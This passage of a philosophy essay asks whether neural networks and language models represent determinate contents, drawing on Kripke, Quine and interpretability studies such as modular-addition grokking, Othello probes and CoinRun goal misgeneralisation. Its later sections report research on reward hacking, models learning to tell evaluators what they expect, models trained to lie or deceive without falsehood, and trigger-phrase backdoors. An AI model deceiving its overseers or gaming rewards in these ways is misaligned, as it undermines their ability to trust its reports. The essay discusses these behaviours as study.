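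This answer is harder to apply to neural networks. The people who train a network to add intend it to add, and they count wrong answers as errors. But they do not choose the steps it uses to add, and may not know what those steps are. Their intentions might therefore settle which function the network is supposed to compute, but not what any of its internal states represents.

James Ross drew a different conclusion from similar premises in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992). He argued that no physical process settles whether it is carrying out addition or another function that gives the same results as far as the process goes. But he held that people do add, and that they use exactly one form of inference when they reason, so he concluded that such thinking is not wholly physical. He thought it would be self-defeating to say that people only approximate addition, because saying so requires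 grasping exactly what addition is. He believed that machines only simulate adding.

Ross accepts premises much like 1 and 2 of the argument from determinate content, but he does not appeal to what thinking is like. His conclusion about machines would therefore hold even if they were conscious, provided their experience was a physical process. It depends entirely on the claim that physical processes do not determine which function they carry out, so anyone who thinks that naturalness or biological function can determine this will reject his conclusion.

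### A network that adds by turning a wheel

In "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 positions, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 68 + 57 is 125 − 113 = 12. The researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

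They then studied the weights and found a method that nobody had programmed. The network treats each number as an amount of rotation. At a given speed of turning, f, it works as follows:

1. It represents the numbers a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles 2πfa/113 and 2πfb/113.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, in effect using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar rule for sines.
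3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113).

A cosine is greatest when the angle is zero, so the number that equals a + b modulo 113 gets the highest score. The network calculated these scores at five speeds and added them up, which made the right answer stand out more. The network failed when the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these speeds, but removing the other speeds did no harm.

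The network was not looking up memorised answers, because most of the sums were not in its training data. It was not computing Kripke's original quus either, or it would have answered 5 to 68 + 57. Kripke's objection that dispositions are finite does not apply, because the task has only 12,769 cases and the researchers could test them all. The mechanism also gives us some reason to extend the function beyond those cases. The number 200 has the same angle as 87, so if someone added 200 as an input with its proper angle, the rest of the network would treat it correctly.

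The mechanism also gives a physicalist a way to distinguish a procedure from its breakdowns. If the network gets a few sums wrong, we can check whether it is still combining rotations in the usual way while small disturbances tip the scores towards wrong answers. A sceptic can describe a more complicated procedure that includes the disturbances, and the physicalist will have to say that the simpler description is the right one.

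But the mechanism does not settle which numbers the symbols stand for. Suppose each symbol stands for twice its usual number, modulo 113:

| What the network does | Usual reading | Doubled reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given "3" and "5", answers "8" | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| Given "68" and "57", answers "12" | 68 + 57 = 12 | 23 + 1 = 24 |
| Given "100" and "20", answers "7" | 100 + 20 = 7 | 87 + 40 = 14 |

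All these equations are true modulo 113. We could multiply by any number from 1 to 112 instead of 2, so there are 112 readings on which every correct answer is true and the network is still adding. The rotations fit all 112 equally well. Doubling the numbers only changes how fast we say the wheel turns, and training the network again from a different starting point can produce different speeds anyway. We could also say that the network combines turns of a wheel and doesn't represent numbers at all.

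Naturalness does not obviously help. The usual reading seems simpler because we already know what "7" means, but inside the network the inputs are 113 unlabelled lines, and any reading has to match each line with a number. The usual reading is favoured because the researchers connected the line labelled "7" to the number seven when they wrote out the training sums, which makes the content derived. If lightning had assembled an identical network by chance, nothing would make the line stand for 7 rather than 14.

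### Addition without an upper limit

There is no largest number, so nobody can test every case of ordinary addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that a language model's finite training data play the same role as a person's finite past use of "+". The models they tested were nearly perfect at adding numbers up to the longest in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from the literature, many of which helped the models add longer numbers, some significantly, but none prevented the collapse.

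Barman and colleagues say that the puzzle about plus and quus predicts this collapse. I think this misreads the puzzle, which makes no prediction about behaviour. Kripke's question would apply just as much to a machine that added correctly at every length anyone tried. The collapse is ordinary evidence that the models had not learned a general procedure for carrying digits. It leaves open whether they were adding but making mistakes on long numbers, or computing a function that was never addition. The same question arose about the man who answers 10 to "6 + 5".

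They make a better point about the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, which appeals to a community. Other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed list of questions and answers. But this difference is a matter of degree, because people complain when a model they use gets a sum wrong, and its developers may then retrain it.

### Whether a network has one correct interpretation

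Nanda and colleagues found one convincing description of their network, but there may be others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to examine every candidate. One network had two inner layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking whether either input is true without the other.

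The researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the same answers as the whole, and tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logical operation. They also started with possible algorithms and searched the network for them. To test an algorithm, they replaced some of the network's internal values with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. Two different algorithms passed the replacement test without error, each in more than one place in the network.

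Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map that matches the network's internal values with the steps of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues show that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which can weight and add the internal values but not transform them in other ways. They conclude that without that restriction, there is no principled way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Lewis similarly left open how to weigh naturalness against fit.

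The researchers had access to every weight, so these results do not come from a lack of data. But they don't prove that no fact settles which algorithm a network uses, because the tests may be too weak. Méloux and colleagues recognise this when they discuss stricter tests. They also suggest that an explanation might only need to help us predict and control a network, in which case it would not matter if there were several. This is sensible for engineering, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks there is a single fact about what the network represents.

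The same methods might also give several equally good descriptions of the walker's brain, as defenders of premise 2 would expect. An opponent can reply that if she can think about a rabbit despite such ties, a network can represent something despite them too.

We could know the algorithm and still not know what it was about. Researchers sometimes find the image that most strongly activates a neuron, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the neuron detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever point out in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that the image is a pattern of pixels and that people supply the label "snout". They imagine discovering that whenever you think about Aristotle, a set of neurons in the shape of Argentina becomes active. That would not mean you were thinking about Argentina. They believe that language models often do think about dogs, but that we cannot establish this just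 by looking inside the models.

### Whether the words of a language model mean anything

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) begins with ambiguous words. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, so her intention must help to settle what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention. If it produced the same sentence, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence was about, and they conclude that the sentence would be meaningless.

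This conclusion does not follow from the ambiguity alone. If the window were empty, the model's sentence would be false on both readings, so it would at least have content, though indeterminate between the two. Their more general argument is stronger. Any set of marks could have endlessly many meanings, and they hold that people's conventions, beliefs and intentions determine which meanings it actually has. If a system had no such attitudes, nothing would give its outputs any meaning. The attitudes they have in mind are implicit and need not be conscious, so their argument is not a version of step 1.

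Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have these attitudes are weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the word is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true only of the first stage of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the standard design for language models, then revises each word's numbers based on the surrounding words, so "bat" has different numbers after "cave" than after "cricket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that because training rewards a model only for predicting text, any beliefs it has must be about patterns in text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, since it treats a system's training goal as a full description of what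 the system does.

A better reason is that the same design can process images, proteins and brain scans, and one cannot tell from the numbers alone which of these they encode. This is Quine's problem again, but it also affects brains, as Pitt's comparison of sense organs with doorbells implies. The account of Sita starts from concepts that already mean the animal or the sports equipment, so it does not explain how her brain avoids the problem.

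In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy the theories of content that philosophers developed for animals and people. They set aside theories on which content is basic or depends on basic phenomenal properties, because it is hard to tell whether a machine has these. They argue that models satisfy the rest, because models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection through training.

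One of their main examples is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the rules or the board. It came to produce mostly legal moves. Researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to identify the position on the board from the network's internal values. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

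This is strong evidence that the network keeps track of something with the structure of an Othello board. However, turning the board through 180 degrees changes neither the opening position nor the rules. We could therefore say that the network represents the turned board, on which "F5" names the square we call C4. A probe for the turned board would have the same error rate, because it would be the same probe with its labels exchanged. If the network represents one of these boards and not the other, the reason must be how people use "F5".

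Several philosophers think that relations to people are enough to make a network's words meaningful. Grindrod argues that theories of mental content are the wrong ones to apply to language models. Drawing on theories of language by Evans and Millikan, he argues that a model can use words meaningfully without having a mind, because the words belong to an existing language. On the theory he takes from Evans, a model can use a name but cannot help to establish what it refers to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen similarly argue that a student who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring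 to the emperor.

Even if that reply succeeds, it shows only that the model has not borrowed the name itself. The model's output could still have derived content because readers take it as English, just as a calculator's display has derived content because people read it as numbers. Such content is compatible with the argument from determinate content, provided that something fixes what the readers mean.

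Cappelen and Dever reject the contrast between people and machines that the idea of derived content relies on. Someone can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned words that physicists had already given a meaning. Her perceptions represent what they do because evolution selected them for it. If her beliefs can have content that comes from outside her, they say, so can a language model's.

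Defenders of the argument from determinate content will deny that the contents of people's thoughts all come from outside them. Pitt and Strawson think that experience fixes the thought that two and two make four, whatever the thought's history. On their view, Cappelen and Dever have shown only that machines can have wide content. The comparison between people and models is quite persuasive to anyone who doubts that thinking has a special experience, because the facts that fix what a speaker means by "quark" are mostly facts about other people, and a model trained on those people's writing is also related to them.

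Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone would not make a language model mean what it says. Krzanowski gives the example of a person who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him. Krzanowski concludes that meaning also requires a commitment to how things are, so that a state can be correct or mistaken for the system itself.

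The example does not refute the phenomenal determination thesis, which claims only that certain experiences of thinking fix content. The copier experiences ink and outlines, but he lacks the experience of thinking what the hieroglyphs say. The example does show, however, that consciousness might not help fix the content of a network's words, because the network's experiences might have nothing to do with the words it produces.

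## What difference indeterminate content would make in an AI system

A robot that fetches a rabbit also fetches a full set of undetached rabbit parts, whichever of the two its internal states represent. So if networks without experience have unsettled contents, the people who use them may never notice. They could notice only if the rival contents would make a system act differently, and some rivals never could.

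### Which rivals could show in behaviour

Whether an AI system's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts never shows in its behavior, provided that we reinterpret its other words to match. A robot that reports two rabbits will put the same things in the hutch on either reading.

The functions that Pautz calls quus₁, quus₂ and so on differ from addition only for numbers that nobody could use, so a machine that computed one of them would never give anyone a wrong answer. But a machine's limit can also fall among numbers that people can use, as it did for the language models that Barman and colleagues tested.

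Engineers mostly worry about more ordinary rival interpretations. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention a system that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It would go wrong when shown a wolf on grass.

| Rival contents | When a system would act differently |
| --- | --- |
| Rabbit, or undetached rabbit parts | Never, if we reinterpret its other words to match |
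| Addition, or a function that departs from it only for unusably large numbers | Only on sums that nobody can pose |
| Wolf, or snow in the background | On the first picture of a wolf without snow |

Rane and colleagues use both the wolf and Quine's rabbit to argue that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. One of their goals is for talking to an AI system to work as well as talking to another person. A system whose word "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts would already meet this goal. The failures they cite all show in behaviour, as the wolf's does. The rabbit example therefore adds little to their practical case.

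### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known ordinary rival interpretations come from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore required the same moves in every training level.

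The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

Success rates can hide the failure. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of them. But a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers thought the trained agent's 3.63-point lead might come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin.

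Better training data can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to steer training towards situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes. The ambiguity also arises in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every multiple-choice question in training was option A, and the model learned to choose by position, although nothing in its training data was false.

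Training data that fit several goals may still produce a system with only one, and further tests can often show which. The CoinRun agent's behaviour also fitted the goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The system as a whole may therefore have had no single goal, even though each part behaved consistently.

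They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training had not favoured colour over shape, but it chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in turn. The agents never had to choose between objects in training. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair.

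The researchers tested whether an agent's choices fitted a single ranking in which each object has a score and the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one over the other. On this model, if an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring at odds of 3 to 1, and a blue ring to a black diamond at 3 to 1, it should prefer the red cross to the black diamond at 9 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Most of the agents' preferences were therefore orderly, although nothing in their training required this.

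In these experiments shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. Goals from the first stage of training also still affected agents after the second. So the same kind of ambiguity in the data can lead to different goals, depending on the network and the order of its training. Researchers have to test the trained system to find out which goal it has.

The training data here correspond to past use in Kripke's puzzle, and the test results show the dispositions that people appeal to in reply. Kripke's objection about mistakes still applies, because the agent went for the red line in some trials, and we can either call these errors or say that its goal was more complicated than "yellow things".

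Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of a goal shows that this choice depends on the probability assigned to each possible goal before observing any behaviour. They then raise the probability of goals that predict what the agent does. The starting probabilities play the role that naturalness plays for Lewis. In the small grid world where they did the calculation, the researchers considered only goals of reaching one particular square, which excluded every quus-like goal from the start. They admit that sensible starting probabilities are hard to choose in general.

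### Probes for what a model takes to be true

Researchers who want to know whether a language model is lying have tried to read its beliefs from its internal states. They run true and false statements through the model and train a probe, like the one for the Othello board, to tell from those states which statements are true. If the probe also works on new topics, the states might encode what the model takes to be true. But the probe could instead be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether people often make the statement.

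Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on LLaMA 30b, an early language model from Meta. The probes did well on new topics but badly on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". About half the statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test statements | Probe's training statements | Accuracy |
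| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | Six other topics | 82.6% |
| Negated scientific facts | The same six topics | 40.8% |
| Negated scientific facts | All seven topics, plus negated statements about companies | 52.6% |

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in general. The figures don't identify the feature. A probe whose output was unaffected by negation would have been wrong about the negation of every statement it had classified correctly, and would have scored about 17 per cent. A probe for what people often say would have scored about 50 per cent, because people rarely say negated sentences such as "Rome is not the name of a country", whether they are true or false. The probes' failure doesn't show that the model had no beliefs, since the model might encode truth in a way that the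 probes missed.

Researchers can test whether a probe detects "true" or "widely said" by using false claims that many people repeat. But even a perfect truth probe would give the same results under all the rival interpretations in Quine's argument, because reinterpreting "earth" and "sun" as he allows leaves every sentence with the same truth value.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) discuss a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's judgements as feedback. It might learn to report its own best guess, or to say what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the second policy earns more reward, and every fully capable system will adopt it. If she makes none, both policies earn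 full reward, and training that judges systems only by their behaviour cannot guarantee that they learn the honest policy. The two policies give different answers about code whose faults are too subtle for her to find, and she can't tell which answer is right. The result doesn't cover methods that examine the system's internals.

Lie detection has other difficulties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained models to lie and then asked them to classify their own statements as truthful or not. Given one lie and one truthful statement, this method rated the lie as more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time on average, and the company's best technique raised this only to 88 per cent. A statement can also mislead without being false, so even a probe that detected every falsehood would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM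 Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If it represents that an earthquake happens, this could be a belief, a goal or a supposition. He therefore proposes thought logging, which would record a system's most important beliefs, goals and similar states over time.

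The distinctions that Chalmers uses to motivate the log would all eventually show in behaviour. A system that wants an earthquake will act differently from one that expects an earthquake. The log would have to specify whether the CoinRun agent's goal was the coin or the end of the level, but it would not matter if it recorded "rabbit" where "undetached rabbit parts" fitted equally well. Chalmers also allows the log to include map-like representations, such as a mouse's sense of where things are, whose contents might be sets of possible situations. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are present in the same situations, so a log written in such terms could not distinguish them, and the question of which to record would not arise.

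Chalmers also wants to avoid the dispute about whether AI systems have minds. He suggests that even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, in a broad sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind. The project can therefore go ahead whether or not the argument from determinate content is sound. A defender of the argument can say that a log of a system without experience is only a useful description of the system, and an engineer could accept this without changing the log.

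### Whether determinate content does anything in people

If Quine's rival contents make no difference to what a machine does, they seem to make none to what a person does either. Suppose the walker's experience determines that she is thinking of a rabbit and not of a rabbit stage, and she says "rabbit" and reaches for her camera. If events in her brain are enough to cause this, she would have done the same had her experience made her thought about rabbit stages, or left its content undetermined. Determinate content would then be real but have no effect on what she does.

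Pitt discusses a more general version of this problem. It consists of four claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behaviour.
2. They cause the behaviour they do because of their contents.
3. A state has its causal powers because of its intrinsic properties.
4. Content is not an intrinsic property.

Fodor and Dretske accept the fourth claim because they think content depends on relations to the world. Pitt rejects it because he holds that content is a type of experience and that experience is intrinsic. But he admits that if experience is not physical, we cannot understand how it could give a state causal powers. He therefore adapts Dretske's answer about a thermostat. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools, which switches on the furnace, but an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because its bending indicates temperature.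 Similarly, Pitt says, the logic student's brain states do the causing, but her conscious practice connected them.

This explains how content could matter when different content would have led to different connections. If the strip had bent in response to humidity, the engineer would not have connected it to the furnace, and if the student had learned another rule, she would have practised other inferences. But if the walker had always thought of rabbit stages, she would have said and done the same things. Nothing in Pitt's account suggests that her brain would have developed differently.

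Pitt adds that consciousness must have helped shape our brains during evolution, because causes in the world could not have favoured three-angled figures over three-sided ones. But natural selection acts on what creatures do, and touching a triangle's corners is a different act from running a finger along its sides. Selection or learning could therefore favour the first over the second without consciousness. If a distinction never affected what creatures did, selection could not favour it even if they were conscious of it.

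Defenders could deny that physical causes are sufficient. Pitt doubts Papineau's argument that physics leaves no room for other causes, because physiologists have not shown that consciousness has a physical explanation. But even if experience affects the brain, thinking of rabbits would have to affect it differently from thinking of rabbit stages, and no defender has said how.

The other option is to accept that this part of content causes nothing. It could still be real, but the evidence for it would be weaker. Philosophers who call it obvious that they are thinking of rabbits and not of rabbit stages would say so even if it were false, since the fact has no effect on what they say. Physicalists who think that naturalness settles what thoughts are about face a milder version of this problem. On their view, the physical facts that fix content do cause what people say, but people would say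 the same things if the correct ranking of contents favoured rabbit stages.

### Lies and frustrated desires

What a system's states represent could still matter morally where behaviour doesn't reveal it, for example in determining whether the system is lying. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it gives what the system itself considers most probable. Suppose a system says there is no rabbit in the field while its internal states represent one there. On the rival reading, it denies that there are undetached rabbit parts while representing that there are some. The answer is dishonest on both readings, so a system whose content is indeterminate in this way can still lie. A system with no content at all could not lie, and its false answers would be more like misprints in a field guide, though they would mislead people just as badly.

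It is harder to say whether a system deceives on purpose. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that other researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically or merely carrying out a conditioned reflex, and they think the question may have no settled answer for current models. Some of the difference would show in behaviour, since a strategic deceiver would try something else if its usual method stopped working.

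Desires raise a harder problem. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on one prominent view, a being can be harmed only if it has desires that can go unsatisfied. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin and reaches the end of the level. If it wanted to reach the end, its desire was satisfied. But Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognise the coin elsewhere. In that case, we could say the agent wanted the coin, mistook its position and failed to get it.

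More tests would help, but an interpreter can always defend attributing an odd desire by also attributing an odd belief, as in the example of the soup that turns into a kangaroo. Lewis rules out such interpretations by requiring that beliefs fit the evidence, but we can't apply his rule to a network until we know what its inputs represent. The choice between these interpretations affects whether the desire was satisfied, unlike the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts.

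The strength of a desire is also unclear. Langosco and colleagues note that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number does not change which actions are best. An agent that cared twice as much about everything would therefore act the same way, and Chalmers says there is no obvious absolute scale for desire. With people, we can also ask how much a disappointment hurts, so experience may settle how strong a desire is when behaviour does not. But that experience is an emotion, not the special experience of thinking that premise 3 requires.

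Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a being may also need to be conscious to be harmed. If so, a network without experience cannot be harmed, whatever its states represent. Indeterminate desires would matter only if a system without experience could be harmed. In that case, there might be no fact about whether a particular run of CoinRun had gone well or badly for the agent.
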